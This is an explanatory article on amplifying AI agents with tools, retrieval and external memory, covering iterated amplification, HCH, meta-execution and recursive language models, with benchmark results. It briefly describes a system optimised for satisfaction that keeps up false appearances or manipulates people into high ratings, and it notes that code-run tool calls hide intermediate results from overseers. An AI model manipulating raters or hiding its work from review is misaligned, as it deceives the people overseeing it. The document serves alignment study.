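# Tools, retrieval and external memory as ways of amplifying an AI agent

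## What it means to amplify an agent, and where tools come in

In AI alignment research, amplification means using an AI agent to build a more capable agent that should still try to do what the people responsible for it want. An agent is any system that takes in observations and chooses actions; in the simplest case, the observation is a question and the action is an answer. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described the idea in October 2016 as a step towards training AI systems for work that people can neither do nor check on their own. Most accounts focus on one method, in which copies of an agent work on the pieces of a hard question and a person combines the results. An agent can also do more with a calculator, a search engine or a notebook than without one, and Christiano's definition covers these additions too.

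### Tasks without a training signal

A machine learning system needs a training signal, a measure of how well it is doing that it can use to improve. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where that signal can come from. In Go, a program can work out who won. No program can tell whether a car is driving "well", but a person can demonstrate good driving or judge an attempt. Other tasks are "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. One person can neither do these tasks nor take in enough of the situation to judge how well they are done.

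Developers could in principle wait for real results, such as economic growth over several years, but these come far too slowly to learn from. They therefore tend to substitute something they can measure. Users' reported satisfaction is a fair stand-in for benefit to society until a system optimises hard for it. The system may then keep up false appearances or manipulate people into giving high ratings. This difficulty is still current. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes human oversight as the bottleneck for increasingly capable agents and lists amplification among the proposed remedies.

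Amplification assumes that a person who cannot do a whole task can often do a small piece of it and say how the pieces fit together. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) gives the example of defending a computer network. No one can do this alone, but a person can split the job into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers and how the two might combine, and can tell whether a particular line in a log file looks suspicious.

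### The loop

The training procedure that grew out of this bet alternates between two operations.

1. A person H takes a question that is too hard for the base agent, A.
2. H works on the question with A's help, calling A as often as necessary. The whole arrangement, H together with all those calls, is the amplified agent A⁺. It is slow and expensive, and it should give better answers than A.
3. A training run produces a new model that gives quickly the answers A⁺ reaches slowly. This is distillation.
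4. The new model takes A's place, and the loop starts again.

In symbols, with A<sub>t</sub> for the agent after round t:

A<sub>t+1</sub> = Distill(Amplify(H, A<sub>t</sub>))

At the start A may answer at random, so H ignores it and answers alone, and A simply learns from a person. Once A can handle simple questions, H can answer slightly harder ones by breaking them into simple pieces. A then learns to answer those harder questions, and the process repeats. The gain per round can be small. Christiano and colleagues point out that it is enough for a team of ten agents to do 10% better than a single agent, because the single agent can still learn from the team.

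The overseer is whoever or whatever supplies the training signal and judges the agent's work. In the first round, the overseer is effectively H alone. After that, it is H assisted by the current A, so the overseer becomes more capable along with the agent it trains. The simplest form of training is imitation, where the new model learns to reproduce the answers of A⁺. Alternatively, A⁺ can score answers, and the model is trained to get a high score.

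*Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Ajeya Cotra's summary of Christiano's scheme, relies on a comparison with AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, which learned in much the same way. The program's neural network proposes moves, a search through possible continuations uses those proposals to find better moves, and the network then learns to predict the search's result. The search is the amplification step, and the training is the distillation step. In Go, the search can aim at winning, but Christiano's scheme has no outside score, so the goal is expressed only in how H chooses subquestions and weighs the answers.

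In 2018 Christiano and colleagues tried the loop on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a graph, using a hand-written algorithm in place of the person. Their models learned almost as quickly as models trained directly on the correct answers. The algorithm answered only 6,000 to 24,000 queries per problem, whereas ordinary training required tens of millions of examples. Because no person took part, the experiments don't show whether people can usefully break up real tasks.

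"Distillation" and "amplification" are now also used more loosely. *SAGE-32B* (2026) describes a "Distillation and Amplification" pipeline in which a teacher model from DeepSeek works through computer tasks with tools, and a smaller model trains on five million synthetic records of such work. This pipeline distills a tool user, so it is relevant to what follows, but unlike the trained model in Christiano's loop, the small model doesn't help build its own teacher.

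### Tools in the original definition

Christiano's 2016 definition is broader than the loop. He defined capability amplification as the problem of using a policy A, which maps inputs to outputs, to implement a strictly better policy A⁺. "Better" doesn't take into account the time or resources used, so A might run for a second and A⁺ for a day. The process that implements A⁺ may start any number of agents that follow A, copy them and let them interact. It may also include people who think about the problem themselves, and "any other tools that we have available".

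His worked example is whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water. When asked this directly, A replies "I don't know." A person then asks A how to quantify solubility, and A answers that you measure how much of the substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water. The person asks how much salt dissolves in a litre, and A says 360 grams. Asked the same about sugar, A says 2 kilograms. The person concludes that sugar is about six times more soluble, so A⁺ has answered a question that A could not answer alone.

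A supplied a method and two figures. The person chose the questions and did the division, which a calculator could have done instead. A had every fact the answer required and failed only to combine them, which is when breaking up a question works best. If A had lacked the figure for sugar, more copies of A would probably not have helped, because copies rearrange what an agent already has. Some tools can add information the agent lacks, so a search engine might have settled the matter at once.

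When Christiano considers repeated amplification, he defines H as the behaviour of a human plus all the tools at that human's disposal other than A. The sequence starts with ∅, an agent that never does anything. Its amplification, ∅⁺, can draw only on H, so it is a person with their tools. The next agent, ∅⁺⁺, draws on H and ∅⁺, and since ∅⁺ consists only of H, so does ∅⁺⁺. The same holds at every later stage. Under some mild assumptions, the sequence converges to a fixed point, a best policy that this way of amplifying can define. Every part of that policy is a person with the tools H had at the start, so a different set of tools can give a different limit.

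The part of the definition that covers tools drew little attention. Christiano named two approaches to the problem, studying how agents can collaborate on the pieces of a task and studying how good reasoning is composed of simpler steps, and neither is about tools. The 2018 experiments concentrated on delegation to copies, though Christiano also sketched a version in which the agents share an external memory and run programs on it. In Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), the amplification step is a human who answers a question with access to a model, and the description no longer mentions other tools. The limit of repeated amplification there is HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", an enormous tree of people who pass questions to one another. Part of its appeal as a safety proposal is that it consists only of people, which is no longer quite true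 once they have search engines.

### What amplification can and cannot reach

Christiano uses the term reachability to describe how far repeated amplification can go. He defines it for a class of policies that one can run efficiently, such as everything a ten-layer neural network can do. A policy C is reachable from A if A⁺ is at least as good as C, or if a chain of policies within the class leads from A to C, each no better than the amplification of the one before. The intermediate policies have to belong to the class because one must be able to train each of them. Ideally, every policy in the class would be reachable from ∅.

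An obstruction divides the class of policies into a lower and an upper part, such that amplifying any policy in the lower part yields one that is still worse than every policy in the upper part. Christiano gives an artificial example. Suppose a person's brain holds a random function f that assigns a 0 or a 1 to every string of bits, and the only way to learn a value is to dictate the string to that person at one bit per second. If the amplification procedure lasts N seconds, nobody can ask about a string of N+1 bits. An agent trained on the results can know f only for strings of N bits or fewer, and amplifying that agent gives the person no more time to listen. A calculator does not help, because f is random and cannot be calculated. A notebook does not help either, because nobody can obtain the values for longer strings to write them down. Only a tool that already contained f would help,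 and the example rules that out.

Whether such a gap matters depends on what f encodes. If f is noise, the gap doesn't matter. If f encodes the fine detail of someone's values, Christiano thinks the loss is tolerable, because an agent could still understand that people want to avoid anything terrible and stay in control of their machines. The gap is a problem if f encodes how to make accurate predictions, because agents without f may be outcompeted by agents that have it.

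He also describes a more realistic difficulty. Suppose H is a person who works for one day and has never learned calculus, and the task is to write a very good textbook on general relativity. No single copy of H may be able to understand the theory within its day, so the understanding would have to be spread over many copies that together still write correct sentences. A search engine would easily solve this by finding a textbook that a physicist has already written, but the capability would then come from outside the tree, and the overseer would have to trust the physicist.

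### What should survive: intent

Intent is what an agent is trying to do, and an amplification step preserves it if the amplified agent still tries to do what the overseer wants. The notion comes from *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (April 2018), where Christiano calls an AI aligned with an operator H when it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". He calls this property "intent alignment" in a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP.

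The definition covers an agent's motives, not its knowledge or skill. An assistant who buys apples because he thinks H likes them, when H prefers oranges, is mistaken but still aligned. So a tool that makes an agent better informed does not make it better aligned by this definition, and an agent that passes on a wrong figure from a faulty database in good faith has not changed its intent. Christiano admits that the concept is imprecise, since it is unclear what "trying" means for a trained model. He thinks it is a mistake to infer a model's aims from its training objective, just as it would be a mistake to say that people aim to reproduce as much as possible because evolution selected for it.

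### Three kinds of addition

A tool here is a component that an agent can call and that is not a copy of the agent. *What Are Tools Anyway?* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) defines tools for language models more technically, as function interfaces to computer programs that run outside the model. In the basic arrangement the paper describes, the model writes the name of a tool and its inputs as ordinary text, a server runs the program, and the result replaces the call in the text. The model then continues from there. The calls an agent can make are part of its action space, the set of all actions it can take.

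Agents are given tools because a language model on its own is limited. *OpaqueToolsBench* (2026) points out that its knowledge is frozen, that it cannot act in the world, and that it is often unreliable even at adding numbers. Wang and colleagues sort tools along similar lines, into those that compute, those that perceive and those that act. There is no standard classification. NIST, the US standards institute, noted in connection with a workshop of about 140 experts that nobody had yet attempted a comprehensive taxonomy of agent tools. The participants proposed several ways to structure one.

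For amplification, a slightly different sorting is more useful:

- Additions that compute, such as a calculator or a code interpreter running a self-contained program. They work out what follows from inputs the agent already has.
- Additions that bring in information or act outside, such as a search engine, a weather service or a program that sends email. Perception and action belong together here because both connect the agent to a world that the overseer does not control.
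- Additions that store, from a scratchpad to a permanent archive of notes.

Storage needs separate discussion because of how amplification treats time. An episode is one self-contained task, after which the agent starts afresh. In one of Christiano's simplest schemes, a copy of A writes a hint for another copy and then ceases to exist. An archive that later episodes can read changes this arrangement, but a scratchpad erased at the end of the episode does not.

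Real tools can fit more than one of these categories. A search engine computes when it ranks documents and brings in information when it fetches them. A single database command can do arithmetic, read records and alter them, depending on what the agent writes in it, so a tool's name does not determine which kind of addition it is.

Cotra's summary of the scheme allows for such components: its amplified system consists of H, many copies of A and "aids", such as external memory. The hope that the finished system stays aligned holds only if any parts that are not learned, such as search or logic, are also "built to preserve alignment". That condition sounds easy to meet for a calculator, but not for a search engine over pages written by strangers. So for each kind of addition, one has to ask whether it preserves the agent's intent, and whether the overseer and the training that distils the agent's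 work into a new model can keep up with what the addition makes possible.

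## How a calculator, a program or a shared memory fits into a tree of subquestions

In a tree of agents that pass subquestions to one another, a calculator can replace an agent at the end of a branch. A program can process data that no agent reads, and a shared memory can hold a question too long for any one agent to take in.

### HCH and strong HCH

Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH*, first posted in January 2016, describes such a tree with no limit on its size. A man called Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as he would if he had the machine to help him. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, and so on.

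If Hugh passes every question on to the machine unchanged, the copies form an endless chain and none of them does any work. Vaniver, a commenter on the post, describes an approach that works, in which Hugh answers the questions he can and splits the others into smaller ones. Given a mathematical conjecture, he might see that three lemmas would be enough to prove it and ask for a proof of each. Copies in different branches can't see one another's work, so they may prove the same lemma thousands of times.

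When another reader asked what a modest tree could do, Christiano considered ten levels of people, each with one day to think and ten subquestions to hand out. He guessed that people who started with no calculus might get as far as general relativity, but admitted that most people were less optimistic. That tree would take about 1.1 billion days of work, or three million years. The reader doubted his guess, because one day isn't enough to become fluent even in calculus.

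Nobody can build HCH itself, so a real system has to approximate the copies, for example with a model that predicts what a person would say after consulting that same model. Christiano pointed out that the result can't be more capable than the predictor inside it, but didn't know whether it would be as capable.

In plain HCH, the copies exchange only text. Strong HCH also lets them ask follow-up questions and exchange pointers, which are short references to data or other agents. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, by the non-profit Ought, gives an example. An agent asks another how big a football field is and learns that an American one covers 4,351 square metres. It can then ask "What about a soccer field?" because it has a pointer to a version of the other agent that remembers the first exchange.

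Ought wanted schemes that real people could carry out, so in its catalogue each person, H, has 15 minutes, and the whole scheme may call on H at most n times. The simplest use of those calls is iteration, where each H leaves notes for the next. With three calls, this gives

H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init")))

where x is the task, the number shows how many calls remain, and the last entry is the partial answer so far. In recursion, H hands out subquestions instead, and as n grows without limit, recursion becomes HCH.

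Recursion complicates H's 15-minute limit. If the clock runs while H waits for answers, the whole tree has to finish in that time, but stopping the clock gives H extra time to think. Ought preferred to stop the clock and have a different person continue from H's notes once the answers arrive. It also considered having H write a simple program in advance to combine the answers, which is close to what some current language models do.

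The workspace, the page H works on, can contain a computer. Ought's options include a notebook that runs code and a complete virtual machine with a desktop. H would see only a fixed-size part of the workspace at a time, so each decision would stay small however much the machine held.

### Universal amplification

In 2016, Christiano sketched "universal amplification", a tree with programs and a shared memory. It builds on simpler schemes in which a leading agent asks copies of itself for help, and those copies can create further copies.

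1. An observation arrives, such as a question with a long document attached. The scheme writes it to a large external memory and tells the leader only where it is.
2. The leader creates other agents and asks them questions, and they can do the same. Their messages may contain pointers into the memory. In Christiano's example, the leader asks an agent whether it can tell [x] from an array of random bytes, where [x] is a pointer to the data.
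3. Any agent may take the action "execute [P]", where P is a program. P runs on the external memory, and the agent sees what P returned, if anything.
4. The leader decides what the whole system should do. It can also leave the last step to a program, by ordering the system to output whatever action P returns.

Suppose the observation is a record of ten million connections to a company's servers, and the question is which look suspicious. The leader cannot read the record, but it can run a program that counts connections by address, ask one agent to examine the busiest addresses and another to suggest what else to count, and finally run a program that compiles the suspects into a list. The memory only has to last until the list is finished, so it is a working memory store, meaning external memory that serves one task and is then discarded.

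The leader may send out a list it has never read. This lets the system produce answers longer than any agent could write, but the overseer has to trust the program that compiled the list as well as the agents who asked for it.

### Pointers

Without pointers, the people in Ought's schemes could not even sort a list of a million items, because nobody could pass the list to the first of them. The same limit applies to answers, so an agent could not ask another for an essay if the essay had to fit into a short reply.

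In Ought's notation, square brackets mark a piece of a message as separate data. If an agent asks "What is [300] * [5019]?", the recipient sees "What is #1 * #2?" The recipient can open #2 to see 5019. It can also ask a third agent whether #1 equals 1 without opening #1 itself.

A book is stored as a linked list, in which each entry holds a piece of text and a pointer to the next entry. In Ought's example, which uses the opening of Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged*, an agent that has to summarise the novel receives one pointer, opens it, and sees the first sentence and a second pointer. After a few sentences, it can stop and ask another agent to summarise the rest. The pointer to the rest takes up no more room than a pointer to a single word, so a small workspace is enough for a very large input.

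An agent's actions can depend only on data it has looked at, so its work can be reused. To find the length of a list, for example, an agent asks whether the list is empty. If so, it replies 0. If not, it asks for the rest of the list after the first item, asks how long that is, and adds 1. These two cases cover lists of any length and content, so the system can record the agent's actions once and repeat them, in effect as a program, without calling the agent again.

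Agents with recursion and pointers can carry out any computation that a computer can. Ought gives two reasons. First, the system works much like the programming language Scheme, and a well-known textbook shows how to write a Scheme interpreter in Scheme itself, so agents could follow that interpreter's rules by hand. Second, agents could simulate a universal Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each agent performs one step and needs to see only the current place on the tape. The tape is a linked list with pointers in both directions, because the machine can move either way.

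Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) uses the Turing machine to measure how much pointers add. Hubinger models the person as a procedure that can solve any problem in P, the class of problems whose solution time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. He then looks for problems that a perfectly trained model would answer correctly if the person followed a suitable strategy. In his strategy, each agent performs one step of the machine and passes the rest to a copy.

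Without pointers, each agent has to copy out the whole tape, which limits the strategy to PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Hubinger soon found a better strategy, in which agents ask only which symbol is at one position after a given number of steps. Each agent then has to write down only two numbers, so plain HCH can solve the problems in EXP, those a computer can solve in exponential time. With pointers, the length of the tape doesn't matter, so the tree can run any Turing machine that eventually halts and answer every yes-or-no question that a computer can settle.

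Readers disagreed about what this means in practice. One objected that no physical machine can solve problems outside P, so nobody could train the perfect model in the proof, and safety arguments about that model would not cover a real one. Another thought the ideal case was still worth knowing about but that complexity classes describe people poorly, because a person can solve a small logic puzzle from a family that is probably outside P, yet can't multiply a trillion numbers, which is a problem in P.

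A calculator can save a lot of work in a real tree, which has a limited number of agents who make mistakes. It adds nothing to what a tree with pointers can compute in principle, because enough agents could always do the calculator's work. It also doesn't help with the harder part, which is finding the right program through a series of short tasks. Universality guarantees only that agents can run that program once someone has found it.

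### Meta-execution

Christiano later preferred a scheme called meta-execution, which he described as essentially a formal version of universal amplification. Everything in it is a message, made up of text and of pointers to other messages or to agents. A large object is a tree of messages. The computation begins with a single message that asks what an agent in state [red] should do after receiving input [blue], where both brackets are pointers. An agent working on this question sees the top message and nothing beneath it. It has four operations:

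- follow a pointer and look at another part of the tree
- create a new agent and receive a pointer to it
- send an agent a message and see the reply
- reply to whoever asked the question, which ends its own work

Agents can build new messages but can't alter existing ones, because an agent that altered a message would have to know how every other agent was using it.

The last reply is also a message, so the scheme has to turn it into an action. It does this through chains of further questions that each end in a yes or a no: what the first character of the output is, what code number that character has, whether the number is zero, and whether it is odd or even.

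A budget keeps the tree finite. The first agent might start with 10⁹ operations, and looking at an object or sending a message uses one. The sender of a message must also give the recipient part of its remaining budget, and the recipient returns whatever it doesn't use. An agent with nothing left must reply at once, but it can reply with an explanation and a request for more.

The "meta" refers to an extra layer, which Ought explains with two trees. When a person in the first tree would normally receive the task "Read this book and tell me why x did y," the second tree instead receives the question "What action should we take in context #1?" Here #1 is a pointer to the original task, which is split into words and then into letters. People in the second tree can often choose an action after opening only a few pieces.

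This takes far more work than showing someone the task. But a choice that depends on only a few words applies to every task that shares those words, so the system can store and reuse it. It also improves security. If reading a whole text would cause a person to malfunction, the agents may be able to analyse it piece by piece without anyone reading all of it.

This version no longer has the action "execute [P]". Agents in meta-execution can still compute anything, but they have to do it themselves, message by message. The easiest way to add a calculator would be to let agents message it as they message each other, sending an expression and getting back a number. An interpreter would also require a change to the budget, because one message can start a billion steps of computation and the existing rules would count only a single operation.

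### One multiplication, done twice

Ought illustrates recursion with the question "What is 351 * 5019?" The agent at the top asks three subquestions, each of which goes to a different agent:

1. What is 300 × 5,019? The answer is 1,505,700.
2. What is 50 × 5,019? The answer is 250,950.
3. What is 1,505,700 + 250,950 + 5,019? The answer is 1,761,669.

The agent at the top replies with the last figure. If each subquestion goes to an agent that can answer it directly, this takes four agents. With a calculator, the top agent enters 351 × 5019, reads 1,761,669 and replies, which takes one agent and one tool call. The difference grows quickly with the size of the numbers. Long multiplication of two 1,000-digit numbers involves a million products of single digits, but an agent with a suitable program still needs only one call.

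Errors can enter the tree in several places. The top agent can split 351 wrongly, any of the other three can miscalculate, and any agent can miscopy a figure when passing it up. The top agent also multiplied 5,019 by 1 itself and put the result straight into the third question. If each agent is right 99% of the time and nobody catches mistakes, four agents answer correctly about 96% of the time, but a hundred agents do so only 37% of the time. Ought concluded that a scheme has to amplify reliability along with capability.

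EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, saw accuracy fall in this way when it had GPT-3, a language model from 2020, solve nested arithmetic problems step by step. The model got 66% of problems right at one level of nesting, 39% at two and 17% at three. Splitting the problems up still helped a lot, because the model got only 15%, 4% and under 2% right when it had to answer in one go. These figures are a poor guide to how well current models calculate, but a long chain of steps still fails if one step goes wrong and no later step corrects it.

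The main risk with a calculator is that the agent will turn the question into the wrong expression. If it enters 315 instead of 351, the calculator returns 1,580,985, the correct answer to a different question. The calculator is far less likely to make an arithmetic mistake than a model working alone. Ought's *Interpreters*, a chapter of a 2022 tutorial, shows a language model multiplying 578,921 by 12,312 and getting 7,223,849,252 instead of 7,127,675,352. The model's answer has the right number of digits and is only about 1.3% too high, so a reader could easily accept it. The tutorial's remedy is to have the model write the expression as Python code and let an interpreter evaluate it.

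The two methods also leave a reviewer with different records. The tree records each intermediate figure beside its subquestion. If an agent had dropped a zero and answered 25,095 to the second subquestion, the reviewer could find the error there without redoing the whole calculation. The calculator leaves only an expression and a result. This matters little for a multiplication, because the reviewer can check that the expression matches the question and run it again on another machine. If the tool is a long program that an agent has just written, the reviewer also has to judge whether the program does what the question requires, because running it again would only repeat any mistakes in it.

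Even a tree of agents doesn't record everything. Ought's *Patchwork*, a working test bed for HCH, gives agents four actions: ask a subquestion, write on a scratchpad, unlock a pointer and reply. A reviewer can open the workspaces afterwards and see what an agent asked and answered, but not which pointers it unlocked, and so not what it had read before asking or answering. Ought's catalogue also includes a command called "reflect", which turns the whole computation into data that other agents can examine. They could check how much budget went on each kind of operation, or whether any part of the tree searched through more than a million possibilities. They would miss a search that ran inside a program unless they examined the program too.

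In Patchwork, agents can pass on an answer before anyone has opened it, so a failed answer can reach another agent inside a question such as "What is 7 * [I can't answer that question]?" A person might guess a number, but an ordinary calculator would return an error, which is easier to notice.

Ought proposed a more general remedy for mistakes: keeping workspaces open after an agent has replied, so that later agents can make small improvements to any of them. If one corrects the figure for 50 × 5,019, the system marks the workspace above it as stale, and an agent redoes the sum. The top agent no longer has to get everything right on the first attempt. However, the system needs a way to choose which workspace to revise next, because no agent sees more than one.

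### What the tree converges to

Christiano writes Ω for the fixed point of repeated amplification, the policy that further amplification leaves unchanged:

Ω = Amplify(H, Ω)

H includes the person's tools, so a new tool turns it into H′. The limit is then Ω′, where Ω′ = Amplify(H′, Ω′). H appears at every point in the tree, so the new tool does too, and adding it has a much larger effect than giving a calculator only to the person at the top.

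How much Ω′ differs from Ω depends on the tool. A reliable calculator mainly prevents mistakes and reduces the number of agents needed, while a search engine can also add facts that H never knew.

Faults spread in the same way. If a calculator silently rounds any number longer than ten digits, every agent who uses it to multiply large numbers gets the wrong result, and a second agent who checks the work on the same calculator will confirm it. Breaking the multiplication into subquestions small enough to do by hand would expose the fault, which is a reason to keep this slower method available and use it to check a sample of the tool's results.

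Ω is also less well defined than it appears from the equation. In the comments on *Humans Consulting HCH*, a reader asked about an answer so persuasive that anyone who reads it gives the same answer. A machine that always returned this answer would satisfy the definition of HCH. Christiano agreed that H alone doesn't determine HCH unless every chain of subquestions ends. He wrote that if a bad solution exists, someone has to rule it out.

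Building the sequence up from ∅, the agent that does nothing, avoids some of these cases because there is no persuasive answer at the start for later agents to repeat. But a trained model only approximates that sequence and might settle on a different solution. A budget that shrinks with every subquestion is a firmer safeguard, since it forces every chain to stop. A calculator call also ends a branch, because it creates no further subquestions. A call to an interpreter ends a branch only if the program it runs cannot call agents. If the program can, the tree continues inside it, and the budget has to cover those calls as well.

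## Recursive language models: subquestions run from a code interpreter

In a recursive language model (RLM), a language model writes programs that go through a long input, and the programs call further models on pieces of it. It is a working system with most of the parts of universal amplification, Christiano's tree with programs and a shared memory. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab proposed the design in *Recursive Language Models* (2025) to get around the limit on how much text a model can read at once. This limit, called the context window, is 272,000 tokens for OpenAI's GPT-5 (a token is a word or part of a word). A model's answers also get worse well before the window is full. The usual remedy is compaction, in which the model summarises older text to make room, but this fails when the answer depends on details the summary left out.

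### The algorithm

1. The system starts a Python session, stores the whole input there as a variable, and adds a function that sends text to a model.
2. The root model, which has the leader's role, receives only a short description of the variable: its length, its opening words and how to access it.
3. The root model writes code, and the interpreter runs it. The code can search the input, cut it up, or call a model on each piece and store the answers in new variables.
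4. The root model sees its own code and a shortened version of whatever the code printed. It then writes more code.
5. When the code sets a variable named Final, the system returns the contents of that variable as the answer.

Suppose the input is a list of several thousand questions, and the task is to count how many of them ask about a place. The questions aren't labelled by type, so a program cannot pick out the relevant ones with a search. The root model can write a loop that sends the questions to another model, fifty at a time, and stores the label it gives each one. The interpreter then counts the questions labelled as asking about a place.

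Many agents could already delegate work, but they could delegate only a few subtasks because they had to write out each one in words. A recursive language model can instead write a three-line loop that makes a thousand model calls, or one call for every pair of items in a list. If the context window holds K tokens and each turn adds c, the root model gets at most K/c turns. For GPT-5 at 2,000 tokens a turn, that is 136 turns, but each turn can launch any number of calls. The answer can also be longer than the window, because the root model doesn't have to write it out.

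A maximum depth limits the recursion. At depth 0, the code cannot call models. At depth 1, it can call ordinary models, and at greater depths the models it calls have their own Python sessions.

### What recursion adds

Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5 as the root model and the smaller GPT-5-mini for the calls. They compared this with GPT-5 alone and with several other agents on four benchmarks:

- CodeQA has multiple-choice questions about collections of program files.
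- BrowseComp+ has questions whose answers combine facts from several of 1,000 documents, 6 to 11 million tokens in all.
- OOLONG requires a label for nearly every line of a 131,000-token input.
- OOLONG-Pairs asks for every pair of users who meet some condition, such as having both asked about a number or a place.

The scores below are from the 2026 revision of the paper. They are percentages of correct answers, except on OOLONG-Pairs, which is scored by F1, a measure that falls when an answer misses correct pairs or includes wrong ones.

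| System | CodeQA | BrowseComp+ | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Compaction agent | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| Code agent with model calls, input in its window | 24.0 | 0.0 | 40.0 | 28.4 |
| OpenCode, a coding agent, input in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| RLM, depth 0 | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| RLM, depth 1 | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
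| RLM, depth 3 | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

On CodeQA and BrowseComp+, most of the gain comes from keeping the input out of the context window. An RLM that cannot call other models does nearly as well as one that can, and OpenCode does slightly better than the depth-1 RLM on both. Recursion matters when a model has to judge every line. Without it, the root model has to use keyword rules and does worse on OOLONG than GPT-5 alone. But OOLONG has only 50 tasks, so the difference between depth 1 and depth 3 is a single task, and OOLONG-Pairs has only 20.

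More recursion can also lower accuracy. The CodeQA score fell from 66% at depth 0 to 56% at depth 1 and 44% at depth 3 when the root was Qwen3-Coder, an open model. This model often made syntax errors, and each added level gave it more chances to make them. Ought's point that a scheme must amplify reliability as well as capability also applies to a tree of programs.

At depth 1, the average cost with GPT-5 ranged from $0.11 per task on CodeQA to $0.99 on BrowseComp+. Having GPT-5-mini read all the BrowseComp+ documents would have cost an estimated $1.50 to $2.75. On OOLONG, the RLM cost $0.43, compared with $0.14 for GPT-5 alone. The averages include a few very expensive runs in which the root model kept searching for an answer. Qwen3-Coder made thousands of calls on simple tasks until the researchers added a warning to its instructions.

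The researchers also tried LongCoT-mini, a set of long problems with interdependent steps. GPT-5.2 alone solved 38.7%, and an RLM built on it solved 50.6%. The RLM did much better at chess and logic but much worse at mathematics, where the score fell from 26% to 5.6%. The researchers then told the root model to split each problem into self-contained questions, leave all the reasoning to other models, and check each answer before using it in another question. They even forbade it to do mathematics in Python. The overall score rose to 65.6%. When GPT-5.2 worked alone with similar advice, its score fell to 28.6%. The root model's instructions resemble those one might give a person at the top of an HCH tree.

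### A model trained to be the root

Small models performed poorly as the root model, so Zhang and colleagues trained one for the role. They ran Qwen3-Coder as an RLM on 750 tasks and recorded 2,250 runs. They discarded runs that scored zero or ended after one turn, which left 1,072, and used a script to fix common formatting mistakes. They then trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, to reproduce the root model's turns. Training took 48 GPU-hours on an H100.

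The trained model scored a median of 28% higher on the four benchmarks than the untrained one in the same setup, and it ran more than three times as fast. This is distillation, but the trained model still needs the interpreter and the calls. The researchers trained only the root's behaviour, reasoning that answering a single call takes no special skill. They also selected runs by score, regardless of how each run had reached its answer.

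### What a model learns when it sees only its own subquestion

In an RLM, a model that receives a piece of the input has no access to the rest of the computation. This saves space, but it might change what a model learns in training. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), Yang, Li and colleagues tested this with small models that had no code interpreter. Their recursive model writes a special marker to open a subproblem and another to return the answer. The text for each unfinished subproblem is called a frame, and the model sees only the active frame, the one it is working on.

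The task was to evaluate expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit at each step. The model opens square(double(2)) as a subproblem, and within that it opens double(2). This returns 4, the square returns 6, and the final answer is 7. While the model works out the square, its frame contains that expression and the returned 4, but not the addition. For comparison, the researchers trained a second model on the same computations written as one continuous text, all of which it could see. Both models had six layers and roughly 10 million parameters.

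With enough training data, both models were nearly perfect on new expressions of the same kind. The researchers then trained them only on computations of up to 595 tokens and tested them on longer ones. When the computation was 25% to 50% longer than that limit, the recursive model got 99.3% right and the full-text model got 24.5%. At more than five times the limit, they got 76.4% and 9.7%. Some of the recursive model's errors came from individual frames that were longer than any in training. Excluding those cases, it got 85% right.

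A further experiment suggests why the full-text model failed. The researchers planted a shortcut in the training problems by making a number from deep inside the computation always match the final answer, then broke the match in the test. The full-text model gave that number as its answer 92.7% of the time and was right 7% of the time. The recursive model, which could not see the number when it gave the final answer, was right 87.3% of the time. Tests with five other planted shortcuts gave similar results.

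Yang and colleagues also prove a general version of this. Π(x) denotes the active frame of a full text x, and a rule is invariant if its answer depends only on Π(x). Suppose the full-text model has found a rule that fits the training data and is shorter than every frame-only rule that fits. If this rule were invariant, it would give the same answers when shown only the frames. It would then be a frame-only rule that fits, so it could not be shorter than every such rule. The rule must therefore answer some subproblem from its training data differently when that subproblem appears alone.

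This is a reason to keep agents' workspaces separate in an amplification tree. An overseer who checks an agent's answer to a subquestion wants the agent to give the same answer wherever that subquestion comes up. However, the guarantee covers only frames that appeared in training, and the experiments used tiny models doing arithmetic. Isolation also requires the frame to contain everything relevant, and a model that sees only a harmless-looking piece of a task cannot tell what the whole task is for.

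### Several tool calls in one step

Code can also hide intermediate results from a model when no other model is involved. Most agents call tools one at a time, and every result goes into the main trace, the running record of reasoning, calls and results that the model reads before its next decision. To find the distance between two towns, an agent might look up the coordinates of each and then call a third tool to calculate the distance. *HyperTool* (Du, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lets the model write one block of code that makes all three calls and returns only the distance.

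They trained two Qwen3 models on 10,422 records of such work by a stronger model, GLM-5.1, and tested them on MCP-Universe, a benchmark of tasks with real web, map, finance and code-repository tools. The smaller model's accuracy rose from 9.93% to 33.33%, and the larger one's from 15.69% to 35.29%. Training the same models on the same tasks with ordinary one-at-a-time calls raised accuracy to 20.92% and 24.18%, so the blocks account for about 12 points of the gain on the smaller model and 11 on the larger.

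The smaller model used 816,000 tokens per task overall with HyperTool, compared with 955,000 with ordinary calls. The saving was largest in financial analysis, at 78%, but web searches used more tokens. The model did best when it had to put every call in a block, even a single one. Its accuracy was only 26.85% when it could choose between blocks and ordinary calls.

### What the main trace no longer shows

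In one HyperTool run, the agent had to choose a place by comparing driving and walking times. It wrote a block of code that fetched the times for all the candidates, calculated the differences, sorted them and returned the best place. The main trace shows the code and the chosen place, but not the times for the rejected places. If the map service had returned a wrong time for one of those, the code would have sorted it with the rest, and the answer would still have looked reasonable.

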